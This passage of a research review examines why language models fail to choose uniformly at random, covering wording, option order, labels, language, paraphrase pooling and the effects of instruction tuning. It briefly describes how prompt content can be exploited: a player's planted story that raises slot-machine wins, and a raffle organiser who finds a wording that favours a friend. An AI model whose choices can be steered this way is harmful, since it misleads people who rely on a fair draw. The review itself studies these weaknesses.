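Jang and colleagues included a condition with no stated probabilities in their swap test, but they compared it with 70/30 targets, not with an instruction to choose A and B equally often. Ansari asked for "a random integer" without mentioning equal probabilities, and did not test other wordings at scale. In their rock-paper-scissors study, Guo and colleagues told the models to use equal probabilities only in the follow-up, where they also replaced the three moves with six strings of letters.

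Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) also came close to isolating the effect of wording in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*. They asked Olmo-3-7B-SFT, a small open model, to "choose a random number" 30 times, and it answered 42 in 73 per cent of calls. When they placed the request in 30 everyday scenarios, such as picking a number for a raffle ticket, it answered 42 in only 13 per cent. Many of the scenarios leave out the word "random", but they change the rest of the situation too, so the drop does not show that the word itself encourages 42. The model answered each scenario only once, so the 13 per cent is pooled across scenarios, and the model could still have a strong favourite in each one.

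It remains unclear how much effect the words "equally likely" have on their own. Emphasizing randomness does not seem to be enough to make a model choose uniformly. Betley and colleagues used five wordings in their test of leisure activities, including "Ensure it is 100% random", and GPT-5.5's picks still closely followed its stated preferences.

### Longer prompts that ask for variety

People may write these instructions poorly, so Vo and colleagues had a program write them. They used GEPA, in which one language model repeatedly rewrites a prompt to improve another model's score, and set the score to reward less repetition from Olmo-3-7B-SFT. The long, detailed prompt that scored best instructs the model to treat every call as an independent random draw, list 8 to 12 varied candidates, keep each one's probability below 40 per cent, and then pick one. If the user supplies a shortlist and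 no other criterion, the model should sample from it uniformly.

The researchers tried the prompt on 4,442 requests of the form "Choose a random X", with 30 calls for each. They counted a request as biased if one answer made up more than 65 per cent of the replies. The optimised prompt reduced the share of biased requests by about a fifth, from 35.8 per cent to 28.4 per cent. Further training of the model on varied answers reduced it to 21.0 per cent.

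This measure is lenient, because a model that gives one answer 60 per cent of the time counts as unbiased. The requests, such as naming a butterfly or a Disney film, were also open-ended, so they have no fixed list of options from which to calculate a TV. The prompt has the same weakness as the silent steps, because it allows only a single word or short phrase and the model cannot write down the candidates before choosing.

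In a much larger experiment, *Marcus, Marcus, Marcus!*, Smith compared two prompts for picking a first name, using 37,500 calls to five Claude models. About half the calls asked for a male name and the rest for a female name. The simple prompt told the model to choose a name at random. The elaborate one allowed names from any culture or period of history, and asked the model to imagine all of them as "a flat, uniform distribution" before choosing.

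The elaborate prompt more than doubled the number of distinct names, to 1,270 in 18,750 calls. It also added about one bit of entropy, equivalent to doubling the number of equally likely names. The uniform directive is not the only possible cause, because the elaborate prompt also made many more names eligible, and a model can draw more distinct names from a larger pool without choosing more evenly. The totals also combine five models whose most frequent names differ, and most calls with either prompt included random words or characters, which increased variety by themselves.

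Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose less varied names under the elaborate prompt than under the simple one. The entropy of its choices fell from 3.9 bits to 3.1, the equivalent of choosing from about 9 equally likely names instead of about 15. Under the simple prompt, its most common names were familiar ones such as Marcus, James and Emma. Under the elaborate prompt, it chose Amara for 48 per cent of its female names and Hiroshi for 20 per cent of its male ones. When the elaborate prompt asked for a female name and contained no random text, it answered Amara in all 105 calls.

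The simple prompt could be just as bad with another model. Claude Opus 4.5 answered "Marcus" in all 100 calls when asked for a male name without any random text in the prompt.

Smith thinks the models took the elaborate prompt as a request for cultural diversity and responded with names that signal it, such as Saoirse, Ekundayo and Sigriður. The best-answer reading, on which a model picks the name that best fits the prompt, would predict something similar. Describing worldwide variety changes which name fits best but doesn't make the model spread its answers. A user who saw only one reply, such as Amara, might well think the elaborate prompt had worked.

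### Numbers and stories in the context

Prompts usually include more than the instruction, such as a description of a game, a user or an earlier event. These details can affect the choice even when the model is told that every option is equally likely. Bergqvist, Nørgaard and Nelander (2026), in *Prompting Luck*, tested this with gpt-oss:20b, an open model from OpenAI that reasons before it answers. They asked it for three numbers from 1 to 10, as if for the reels of a slot machine, and made about 2,000 separate calls for most versions of the prompt.

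The simplest version asked for three random and independent whole numbers, with equal probability. The model answered "4 9 2" in 369 of 1,994 calls. There are 1,000 possible combinations, so a fair generator would produce each one about twice. The model produced only about 100 different combinations, while an ordinary random number generator produced 862.

When the researchers added a description of the slot machine and its rules, the model's output became more varied, with roughly 160 to 270 different combinations in most versions, though this was still far from what a fair generator would produce. The researchers told the model in both kinds of prompt that the numbers were equally likely, so being more explicit about the probabilities can't explain the improvement.

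The researchers then told the model that a player called Sophie had the lucky number 10, and 10 made up 15.9 per cent of the numbers it chose. In comparable prompts without a lucky number, the share was 1.7 per cent, while a fair draw would give 10 per cent. This is an example of anchoring, in which a number in the context shifts later answers towards it. A prompt that gave the time as 10 o'clock left the share at 1.6 per cent, so not every mention of 10 had this effect.

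The lucky number, 10, made the overall distribution more even because the model otherwise chose it too rarely. A lower total variation distance (TV) can therefore result from one bias offsetting another. The lucky number had little effect on the first of the three numbers, so the extra 10s came mainly in the second and third positions. In early trials of about 100 spins each, telling the model not to be biased seemed to remove the preference for 10.

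Stories about the player had an even stronger effect on the outcome. A spin wins if all three numbers match, which should happen in about 20 of 2,000 spins. Most versions with separate calls produced almost no wins. A version that mentioned that Sophie often wins produced 140. Another, which described how Sophie's late grandmother used to play the slot machine for her and let her win, produced 312, about half of them "7 7 7". Both prompts still stated that every number was equally likely. If an application placed a player's own words in such a prompt, the player could improve the odds by including a similar story.

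## The order, labels and number of the options

When a prompt lists the options, a model's choice can depend on an option's position, its name or label, and the number of other options. If a model told to choose evenly from A, B, C and D keeps answering C, it may favour the letter C or the third position, and we can't tell which without changing the order. The server patrol has the same ambiguity, since C was always the third server in the prompt.

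### A reordered list of actions

Gu and colleagues asked models to sample uniformly from the set {left, right, up, down, fire}, and the models chose "up" most often. When the researchers reordered the set to {up, down, left, right, fire}, the models tended to choose "left" and "right" instead. The words were the same both times, so their order must have affected the choice.

In the first list, "up" was third. In the second, "left" was third and "up" was first. A preference for third place therefore explains much of the change, and Gu and colleagues call the bias "more positional". This preference also fits the experiment by Guo and colleagues in which models preferred meaningless strings near the middle of a list.

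Position doesn't explain everything, though. "Right" was popular when it was fourth in the second list, but "down" was not popular when it was fourth in the first. The models may favor the word "right", or they may treat "left, right" as a pair. Two of the 120 possible orders are too few to tell.

### How rotation separates position from name

Rotating the list puts every option in every position once. Researchers write one version of the list for each option, moving the first option to the end each time, and measure the distribution of answers for each version. The table shows an invented example with four actions, where a uniform choice would pick each action 25 per cent of the time.

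| Order of the list | First place | Second place | Third place | Fourth place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left, right, up, down | left 15% | right 25% | up 55% | down 5% |
| right, up, down, left | right 15% | up 35% | down 35% | left 15% |
| up, down, left, right | up 25% | down 15% | left 45% | right 15% |
| down, left, right, up | down 5% | left 25% | right 45% | up 25% |
| Average for the place | 15% | 25% | 45% | 15% |

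Each action appears once in each column, so the column averages show the effect of position alone. The third position averages 45 per cent, 20 points more than a uniform choice would give it. Averaging the four figures for each action shows the effect of its name. "Up" has 55, 35, 25 and 25, which average 35 per cent. "Left" and "right" each average 25 per cent, and "down" averages 15 per cent.

In the first order, "up" is 30 points above its fair share, 20 because it is listed third and 10 because of its name. Someone who tested only that order might have attributed all 30 points to the name.

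The effects add up neatly here because the numbers are invented. In a real model, third place might help some options more than others, and the averages would not show this. Rotation also keeps most neighbours together ("up" follows "right" in three of the four lists), so researchers sometimes use random orders instead. The averages also pool the four orders, and the total variation distance from uniform is 0.10 for the pooled orders but 0.30 for the first order alone. Reshuffling the list across calls can therefore even out the totals without bringing the choice from any one list closer to uniform.

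Labels are harder to separate from position, because they usually come in alphabetical order. In *PageRecall* (2026), a system that answers questions about research papers chose A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D 22 times over 50 multiple-choice questions. The researchers then rearranged the answer texts but kept the letters in place. This stops the bias from always favouring the same text, but D is still last, so we can't tell whether the letter or the position causes the bias. To find out, researchers have to scramble the letters too, so that the first option is sometimes labelled C.

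### The influence of labels

In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told seven commercial models to choose at random among equivalent options, with 50 calls for each task at a temperature of 1. In one task the four options were empty, so they differed only in label and position. Most of the models favoured C, the third option. The researchers conclude that a label alone can bias the choice, but a preference for the third position would produce the same result.

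Zheng and colleagues also replaced the letters A to D with geometric shapes, Greek letters and random codes. None of these made the choices even, and some made them less even. With Greek letters, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose γ in 86 per cent of calls and Grok 4 Fast in 72 per cent. They think this is because γ is common in scientific writing. But α and β are common there too, and γ replaced C, so it was probably the third option, and its position may have contributed.

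The results with shapes as labels are better evidence that labels matter. In a card-drawing task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always chose the square, which had replaced B. If the options kept their order, changing the labels moved the model's favourite from third position to second, which a preference for one position can't explain.

Ordinary words can have a similar effect. In *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*, Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024) described two equally likely outcomes, stopped the text just before the result, and read the model's probabilities for the next token. They have since updated the test with models from late 2025. Llama 3.3 70B slightly favoured whichever outcome the text mentioned first. Mistral Small 24B also favoured the first outcome when the choice was between heads and tails. Between "Left" and "Right", however,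 it did not switch to "Right" when "Right" came first, so the same model's preference can depend on the order for one pair of options and on the names for another.

Removing the labels doesn't remove the bias either. Tang, Duan and Cai (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, had ten models write multiple-choice questions, with and without the letters A to D on the answers. With letters, Llama models tended to put the correct answer at A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models at B, and Gemini models at B or C. Without letters, the correct answer moved towards first place across the models. But a model writing a quiz may write the correct answer first and then invent the wrong ones, so this experiment doesn't show that models told to choose at random from an unlabelled list would pick the first option.

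Researchers who study questions with correct answers also disagree about the cause of this bias. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites one experiment which found that labels matter more than positions, and other work that reports a preference for the last options. Both effects may well exist, and their relative sizes may vary with the model and the task.

### Options with identical descriptions

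The cleanest way to measure a preference for a position is to make the options otherwise identical. Khan and L (2026, *Maya a1*) did this in November with Laya, a small model that makes decisions for other software. They gave every option the same description and assigned the letters to positions at random, so any preference had to come from the position or the letter.

Unlike an ordinary chat model, Laya reads the question and all the options at once, scores each option and converts the scores into probabilities, without writing any text. Laya was given no instruction to choose uniformly at random, so the experiment measures its built-in preferences, not how well it follows such an instruction.

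| Number of options | Fair share | TV between places | TV between letters | Most likely place ÷ least likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33.3% | 0.060 | 0.064 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 20.0% | 0.058 | 0.030 | 1.4 |
| 12 | 8.3% | 0.216 | 0.125 | 4.9 |

With three or five options, the preferences were small. With 12, the most likely position got 18 per cent of the probability and the least likely got 4 per cent.

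The ratio appears to rise sharply with the number of options, but much of the rise may come from one of Laya's settings. The model uses a temperature of 1.76 for questions with three to five options and 0.5 for those with eleven or more, and the lower temperature widens the differences between the options' probabilities. If the published probabilities include this setting, as the model's normal output does, the ratio of 4.9 would have been about 1.6 at a temperature of 1.76, only a little above the ratio for five options.

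Khan and L also retrained Laya with a layout that gives every option the same position number and prevents options from influencing each other's scores. With 12 options, the TV between places fell from 0.216 to 0.020, so the preference for certain places almost disappeared. The TV between letters fell only to 0.062, so a model made almost unaffected by order can still prefer certain letters.

It is unclear how much of this applies to chat models. Laya changed its answer to 25.8 per cent of 951 questions that have a correct answer when the options were reordered. The researchers gave some of these questions to Gemma 4 31B, an ordinary instruction-tuned model, and it changed its answer to at most 2.4 per cent of the questions in any of three sets.

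Those low figures are weak evidence about random choice, because a clearly correct answer can outweigh a preference for a position. Laya changed its answer for 54 per cent of the questions in the third where it was least confident, but only 8 per cent in the third where it was most confident. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026), a study of similar decision models, found that order mostly affects which of the few highest-ranked options a model chooses. When a model is told to choose uniformly, no option is better than any other, so order should have more influence than it does on a quiz. This is an inference, but the results from the reordered action list are consistent with it.

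### How the number of options changes the bias

Mondal and colleagues varied the number of options more directly. They described abstract choices between outcomes called A, B and so on, and said that all were equally likely. All ten models favoured A, whether there were two, four or six outcomes, and valid mass was high.

| Number of outcomes | Fair probability of A | Lowest of ten models | Median | Highest |
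|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.91 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.79 |

Whether the bias grows with the number of outcomes depends on the measure. The median probability of A rises from 1.7 times the fair value with two outcomes to 2.4 times with six, but the difference between that probability and the fair value shrinks from 0.37 to 0.23. An opponent who always guessed A would be right less often with six outcomes. The test can't distinguish a preference for the letter A from a preference for the first position, and its prompt describes a random event instead of telling the model to choose.

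For numbers, Ansari compared requests for a random integer on five ranges, using 33 combinations of instruction-tuned model and prompt format.

| Range | Most common favourite | Combinations with that favourite | Median TV | Median TV ÷ maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 3 | 30 of 33 | 0.680 | 0.850 |
| 1–10 | 7 | 28 of 33 | 0.736 | 0.818 |
| 1–20 | 14 | 12 of 33 | 0.704 | 0.741 |
| 1–30 | 17 | 14 of 33 | 0.739 | 0.764 |
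| 1–100 | 42 | 13 of 33 | 0.842 | 0.851 |

The median TV is highest for the range 1 to 100, but when TV is divided by its maximum, the bias is about as strong with 5 numbers as with 100, and somewhat weaker in between. The models agree less on a favourite when the range is larger. Nearly all favour 3 on the smallest range, but once the range reaches 20, no number is the favourite of even half the combinations.

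A longer range also contains different numbers, so these results don't isolate the effect of having more options. For example, a model that favors 7 can't choose it from the range 1 to 5. Tuned models also avoid round numbers and the ends of a range, which make up a larger share of a short range than of a long one.

Zheng and colleagues made only 50 calls per model, too few to support their suggestion that a very large set of options partly protects against bias. Bruckner's survey has the same problem. Their evidence is that most models scored above 0.87 out of 1 for evenness when asked for a random four-digit PIN. But even 50 different answers would score only 0.42 against 10,000 equally likely codes, so a score above 0.87 must measure something other than evenness across all the codes.

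### Favourites across ranges and languages

*Deterministic or probabilistic?* (Coronado-Blázquez, 2025) is the largest comparison of ranges and languages. It tested six models, including Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o-mini, on three ranges, in seven languages and at six temperatures. Each combination had 100 independent calls, for a total of 75,600. The prompt asked for "a random number" but didn't say that all numbers should be equally likely.

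The most popular answers were 3 and 4 for the range 1 to 5, 5 and 7 for 1 to 10, and 37, 47 and 73 for 1 to 100. The number 7 was also an option in the longest range, but it was no longer a favourite. A model's favourite therefore depends on the set of options.

Translating the request could also change a model's favourite number. When asked for a number from 1 to 10, models usually favoured 7, but Llama 3.1 8B favoured 8 in Chinese and Russian, and DeepSeek-R1 favoured 5 in Chinese. When asked in Japanese for a number from 1 to 5, Gemini 2.0 mostly answered 1 and otherwise answered 3.

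Sometimes a model kept the same favourite across languages but chose it much less often in some of them. When choosing a number from 1 to 10 at a temperature of 2, Gemini 2.0 picked 7 in every English call, 92 per cent of Hindi calls and 80 per cent of Russian ones. It picked 7 in only 57 per cent of calls in French, 54 per cent in Spanish and 34 per cent in Japanese. Even the Japanese figure is more than three times what a uniform choice would give.

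Models' coin flips also vary with language. In the tests by Zheng and colleagues, GPT 5.1 split its flips 84 to 16 in English and 54 to 46 in Chinese, but gave one side 98 per cent of the time in Spanish. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite split its flips evenly in Spanish but gave the same side every time in Chinese. Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always gave tails in English, Chinese and Spanish, but mostly heads in French.

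No language made all the models fair, so switching languages is not a general remedy. The near-even results are less certain than the extreme ones, since a fair coin gives a split of 60 to 40 or more uneven in about one in five runs of 50 flips. Translation changes both the instruction and the names of the options, so these experiments can't show which of the two caused the difference.

### Bulleted, numbered, lettered and inline lists

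No published experiment appears to compare bulleted, numbered, lettered and inline lists of the same options in the same order when a model is told to choose uniformly at random. The effect of list formatting therefore has to be inferred from the effects of order and labels.

In the closest test, which used pictures, Zheng and colleagues showed models four arrows arranged as a cross, in four quadrants or in a row, and asked for a random direction. The models generally preferred right and up in all three layouts, though the layout affected which of the two they chose more often. Direction mattered more than arrangement in these pictures, whereas "up" lost its lead in the written action list when the order changed. Results from pictures may not apply to text.

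If a prompt numbers ten options and asks for the number of the chosen one, a model could favour the seventh, because most models favour 7 in the very similar task of picking a number from 1 to 10. Bullets avoid this problem because they don't give the options individual labels. But bulleted and inline lists both still put the options in an order, so neither format is likely to make a model choose evenly.

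To test formatting directly, researchers could present the same four options in all four formats and require the model to reply each time with the text of the option it chooses. They would also need to rotate the options within each format, since a format might weaken the model's preference for one position and strengthen its preference for another.

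## Paraphrasing the same instruction

Rewording an instruction can change how often a model picks each option, even when the meaning stays the same, so a bias measured with one wording may be larger, smaller or towards a different option with another. Answers pooled from many wordings can also be evenly spread across the options even if the model always gives the same answer to any one wording.

### Four descriptions of the same coin

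In *Flipping Against All Odds*, Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) described the same weighted coin, which gives a 1 or a 0, in four mathematically equivalent ways. The prompt stated the probability of a 1, the probability of a 0, or both, in either order. They tested 101 coins, with the probability of a 1 rising from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and made 100 independent calls for each coin and description. The table shows the TV between a model's answers and the stated probabilities, averaged over the coins. A perfect generator would score about 0.03 because of chance.

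| What the prompt states | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4.1 nano | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a 1 | 0.251 | 0.177 | 0.176 | 0.205 |
| Probability of a 0 | 0.245 | 0.299 | 0.192 | 0.185 |
| Both, in one order | 0.124 | 0.165 | 0.206 | 0.188 |
| Both, in the other order | 0.164 | 0.190 | 0.230 | 0.224 |

No description was best for every model. Stating both probabilities halved Llama's error in one order, but increased DeepSeek's error in either order. When the prompt stated only the probability of a 1, Llama did worst of the four models and DeepSeek narrowly did best, but they swapped places when it stated both probabilities in the first order. Most comparisons of models use a single wording, so their results could reverse with an equivalent one.

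Only one of the 101 coins is fair, so these figures mostly measure how well models follow unequal probabilities. But wording can matter just as much when the coin is fair. In *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (2024), the probability that a Qwen model started a sequence of flips with heads rose from 0.474 to 0.912 when the prompt named tails before heads.

### Details that should not matter

A model's most likely answer can also change when the request stays the same but the reply starts differently. When Ansari asked Qwen3-1.7B for a random number from 1 to 30, it gave 12 with a probability of 0.807. When Ansari started the reply with "Answer: ", it gave 15 with a probability of 0.993. Ansari calculated these probabilities by enumeration, so sampling noise can't explain the change. Other models were more stable. For example, Qwen3-4B was most likely to give 17 in both cases, with probabilities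 of 0.919 and 0.980.

Renda, Hopkins and Carbin (2023), in *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?*, had already reported large differences between prompts. Their prompt introduced a list of uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, supplied up to ten examples and left the model to continue the list. They ran each setting ten times with newly drawn examples, and the model's distribution differed considerably from one set of examples to another. More examples usually made the distributions more alike and closer to uniform.

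Later papers correctly cite this result as evidence of high variance across prompts, but the experiment did not test paraphrases. The instruction was identical each time, and only the example numbers changed. Most of the models were base models from 2023. Alpaca-7B was the only instruction-tuned model, and its outputs varied more between sets of examples than those of its base model.

### Five prompts that look random together

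In this invented example, a model gives the following answers to five versions of one instruction, and always gives the same answer to the same version.

| Prompt | Answer in every call | TV |
|---|---|---|
| Pick one of A, B, C, D and E, each with equal probability. | C | 0.80 |
| Choose from A, B, C, D and E so that all five are equally likely. | B | 0.80 |
| Select A, B, C, D or E uniformly at random. | D | 0.80 |
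| Draw one letter from A, B, C, D and E, giving each the same chance. | A | 0.80 |
| Give me A, B, C, D or E, with a 20 per cent chance of each. | E | 0.80 |
| All five prompts, used equally often | Each letter in 20 per cent of calls | 0.00 |

Pooling can hide bias in this way but can't create it. The TV of the pool is never higher than the average TV of the prompts, because one prompt's surplus of an option can cancel another's shortage.

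Entropy shows where the variety comes from:

pooled entropy = average entropy per prompt + information the prompt carries about the answer

The average weights each prompt by how often it occurs. The last term, mutual information, is how much seeing the prompt reduces uncertainty about the answer. The equation follows from that definition. *Diversifying Long Prompt Image Generation through Structured Prompt Embedding Space Sampling* (2025) derives it for image generators that receive several rewordings of a prompt, and *RAGEN-2* (2026) uses it to study how training changes the variety of an AI agent's outputs.

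With five equally likely options, the pooled entropy is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. Three very different models could all reach it:

| Behaviour on each prompt | Average entropy per prompt | Information from the prompt | Pooled entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed answer, different for each prompt | 0 | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| A favourite in 60 per cent of calls, different for each prompt, and 10 per cent for each other option | 1.77 | 0.55 | 2.32 |
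| All five options equally likely | 2.32 | 0 | 2.32 |

Only the model in the last row follows the instruction. To tell the three apart, researchers have to send each wording many times. If they send each wording once, they can measure the pooled entropy but not how it divides between the other two terms.

The equation also implies that if a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, ten wordings of an instruction can produce at most ten different answers. Choosing evenly from 1 to 100 would therefore take at least 100 wordings that each produce a different number.

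### Fifty paraphrases in shuffled order

In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) tested this kind of pooling, which they called a prompt ensemble, on DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons before it answers. They used 50 paraphrases of a request to choose among common English words, and listed the words in a random order each time. The number of options ranged from 2 to 64. They made 100 calls for each setting and repeated the whole test ten times.

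When all options were supposed to be equally likely, the ensemble did better than the other standard remedies tested, such as raising the temperature and adding examples to the prompt. Only the paper's own method, in which the model first writes a random string, did better overall. The ensemble did worse when one option was supposed to have a probability of one half, or three quarters when there were only two options.

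Shuffling the options could explain both results. A model that always picks the third word will choose every word equally often across shuffled lists. But if each list has N words, a word that should come up half the time will also be chosen only 1/N of the time. Misaki and Akiba similarly conclude that removing position bias is not enough when the probabilities are unequal.

The paraphrases may therefore have contributed little. The experiment can't show how much, because the ensemble changed the wording and the order together. It also doesn't show how DeepSeek-R1 would choose if given one of these prompts repeatedly, because 64 words have so many possible orders that practically every call had a unique prompt.

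The same paper tested paraphrasing on open-ended requests, which have no list to shuffle. The researchers collected eight replies to each request and scored how many were distinct. Paraphrasing raised the average score from 4.70 to 5.63, but on requests for something random the average went from 6.07 to 5.93. The model had already been asked to vary its answers, which may have left less for paraphrasing to add.

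### Biases that survive pooling

Combining the answers to different wordings gives an even split only if the wordings' biases cancel out, and often they don't. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) asked for a coin flip in 50 different ways, and every model tested still favoured heads overall.

Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, found the same with numbers. They used requests for random numbers to measure and correct the bias of models that grade text and give some scores too often. They had ChatGPT write 100 paraphrases of a plain request for a random integer in a short range, such as 0 to 5. Then they averaged the probabilities that each of five open models assigned to the permitted numbers.

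None of the averages was uniform. Llama 3.1 8B and Prometheus, a model trained to grade text, favoured the highest number. Gemma 2 9B favoured both ends of the range, and the Qwen and Mistral models favoured 1. Averaging over all 100 prompts gave nearly the same result as averaging over the ten most natural for the model. If the wordings had unrelated biases, the two averages would usually differ noticeably, so the wordings probably shared much of their bias, which more paraphrases of the same kind would not remove.

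Placing a description of a grading task before the request did change the average. Paraphrases of a bare request therefore don't cover all the prompts in which a model might have to choose at random.

The preference for the ends of the range is surprising, because Ansari found that instruction-tuned models almost never choose them. The method may explain the difference. The averages cover only the permitted numbers and don't show valid mass, so they may describe answers the models would rarely give.

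### Rewording survey questions

Jang and colleagues reworded prompts to make simulated survey answers more varied. They gave GPT-4o descriptions of 100 imaginary respondents and 100 questions from real American opinion surveys, each with a five-point answer scale. The standard procedure uses the same prompt layout every time. In their alternative, each call randomly combined one of four answer orders, one of three phrasings of the question and one of three ways of placing the respondent's description, for 36 possible combinations.

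This reduced the average TV between the simulated and real answers from 0.46 to 0.36, without any extra calls. The researchers tested the changes separately on 13 of the questions to find out which ones mattered.

| What varied between calls | Reduction in TV | Share of the full method's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Answer order only | 0.064 | 60% |
| Phrasing only | 0.059 | 56% |
| Order and phrasing | 0.105 | 99% |
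| Order, phrasing and placement | 0.106 | 100% |
| Whitespace, punctuation and the prompt's opening | 0.014 | 13% |

Varying the phrasing helped about as much as varying the order, and moving the description added almost nothing. Whitespace and punctuation had very little effect. In a further test on 20 questions, varying them along with the prompt's opening raised the entropy of the answers by 0.003 nats, compared with 0.417 for the full method (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Adding a space or a full stop to a prompt is unlikely to change the answer.

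These results provide little evidence about uniform choice, because the target was the real survey answers and GPT-4o's prompts included no instruction to make all answers equally likely. When a model nearly always gives the same answer, almost any added variety brings its answers closer to the real ones. Suppose the true split is 40/30/15/10/5. A model that always gives the most common answer has a TV of 0.60 from that split, while one that ignores the question and picks uniformly has a TV of 0.30.

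Jang and colleagues tested two open models and found that their method did not merely push answers towards uniform. With Qwen3-8B, for example, the pooled answers were closer to the distribution the model gave when asked to describe public opinion (TV 0.291) than to uniform (TV 0.360). This is good news for simulated surveys, but it also means that rewording does not generally make answers uniform.

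The researchers describe the increase in variety as higher "per-call entropy". This report calls it pooled entropy, because they calculated it from 50 calls spread over 36 possible prompts. An average of fewer than two calls per prompt is too few to show whether GPT-4o became less predictable on any of them.

Jang and colleagues compared one fixed prompt with ten paraphrases, using five open-ended questions and four small open models. The paraphrases raised the entropy of the answers by 0.98 nats on average, while changes to whitespace and punctuation raised it by 0.01. When Qwen3-8B had to name a US city of residence, paraphrasing raised entropy from 0.38 nats to 2.37. Differences between ten prompts can account for at most ln 10, or 2.30 nats, of that entropy, so nearly all the variety could have come from each prompt almost always producing a different city.

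Paraphrasing can also make answers less varied. When OLMo-2-7B was asked to name a main news source, the entropy of its answers fell from 4.65 nats with the fixed prompt to 4.05 when pooled across the ten paraphrases. Pooled entropy can't be lower than the average for the individual prompts, so the paraphrases must, on average, have produced less variety than the original wording.

### When an even total is enough

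A pooled result can be good enough for someone who needs only the totals. For example, a teacher who generates hundreds of quiz questions may not care if the same prompt always puts the correct answer at C, as long as the whole set is balanced. The teacher still has to count how often each position is correct, because the biases of different prompts may not cancel out.

Pooling can also protect the server patrol described earlier. If software secretly picks one of several prompts at random before each inspection, and the pooled choices are spread evenly across the servers, an attacker can't do better than if each server were drawn uniformly at random. But if the software uses the prompts in a fixed order, an attacker who learns the order can predict every inspection.

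In the secret version, the software supplies the randomness by picking the prompt. It could usually pick the server at random instead, which is simpler and doesn't depend on the model's biases cancelling out. Random rewording is more useful for open-ended tasks, such as inventing names, where there is no complete list to draw from.

Even results across many wordings do not help a person who sends one prompt and relies on the answer. If thousands of people each asked a chat assistant, in their own words, to draw a raffle winner from five entrants, all five positions in the list might win equally often even if no single draw was random. An organiser could also try several wordings in private, find one that makes the assistant always pick a friend, and use it in public. The prompt would look fair to the other entrants.

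An instruction to choose uniformly applies to each prompt separately, so a model complies only if its answer distribution for that prompt is uniform. To test paraphrases, researchers could send each of 20 wordings 200 times and report the total variation distance (TV) from uniform for each wording and for the pooled answers. The average TV across wordings would show how well the model usually complies, and the highest would show how badly it can fail when a user happens to pick a bad wording.

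## What training does to random choice

Instruction tuning makes language models much worse at choosing evenly. When asked for a random number, many base models come fairly close to uniform, while tuned versions of the same models strongly favour a few answers. Further training can undo much of this bias, though it sometimes harms other abilities.

### Fifteen models before and after tuning

Ansari compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of 15 models by computing the probability each version gave to every possible answer when asked for a random integer from 1 to 30. The tuned version was further from uniform in all 15 pairs. The table shows seven of the pairs. The highest possible total variation distance (TV) from uniform is 0.967.

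| Model | TV, base | TV, tuned | Modal answer, base | Modal answer, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-4b | 0.135 | 0.966 | 5 | 17 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.196 | 0.946 | 15 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.110 | 0.784 | 22 | 17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.107 | 0.623 | 25 | 14 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.445 | 0.960 | 17 | 15 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.063 | 0.520 | 19 | 17 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.145 | 0.260 | 17 | 17 |

The base version of gemma-3-4b gave 17 a probability of 0.031, slightly below the 0.033 of a uniform choice. The tuned version gave it 0.9996. At the other extreme, tuning changed SmolLM2-1.7B so little that its tuned version is closer to uniform than the base version of Qwen3-1.7B. Base models differ widely, so an untuned model won't necessarily choose uniformly.

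A fair comparison has to control where the answer appears in the reply. Base models don't hold conversations, so Ansari gave them two worked examples of a question and its answer, then the real question followed by "A:". Chat models may put other words before the number. Qwen3-0.6B, for instance, started its reply with "Sure" with a probability of 0.41. Ansari began each tuned model's reply with "Answer: " so that a number was the natural next word for both versions. The comparison leaves out two more pairs because their tuned versions rarely gave a bare number even then.

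The worked examples are still a difference between the two prompts. Neither of their answers, 4 and 9, was the base models' most common answer on any range tested, but seeing two different answers may itself encourage a model to vary its own. Renda and colleagues found that adding examples usually moved a model closer to uniform. Ansari's comparison could therefore overstate the effect of tuning.

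West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, avoided this problem by giving no examples to any model. They told the base version of Llama 3.1 and four tuned versions to generate a random integer "uniformly between 0 and 10", and collected 1,500 valid answers from each. The tuned versions' chi-square distances from uniform were roughly ten or more times the base version's. Their prompt also specified a uniform choice, whereas Ansari's specified only a "random" integer.

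Ansari used one main prompt, in English, and tested no model with more than 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). West and Potts tested models with up to 70 billion, but used only one base model. Nobody outside the companies that make the leading commercial models can run the same comparison on them, because it requires access to the base versions.

### Which numbers tuned models avoid

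Ansari also measured which numbers gain and lose probability. The table gives medians for the range 1 to 100, where 1.00 means no preference.

| Comparison | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| The number 1, relative to the average number between the ends | 0.36 | below 0.0001 |
| The number 100, relative to the same average | 0.41 | below 0.0001 |
| Multiples of 10 from 10 to 90, relative to their fair share | 0.92 | 0.00 |
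| Numbers ending in 5, relative to their fair share | 1.10 | 0.16 |
| Odd numbers relative to even ones, with controls | 1.16 | 2.09 |

Base models already tend to avoid the ends of the range, and after tuning they almost never choose them. Models avoid round numbers only after tuning. When asked for a random number from 1 to 100, a typical tuned model almost never chooses 1, 50 or 100.

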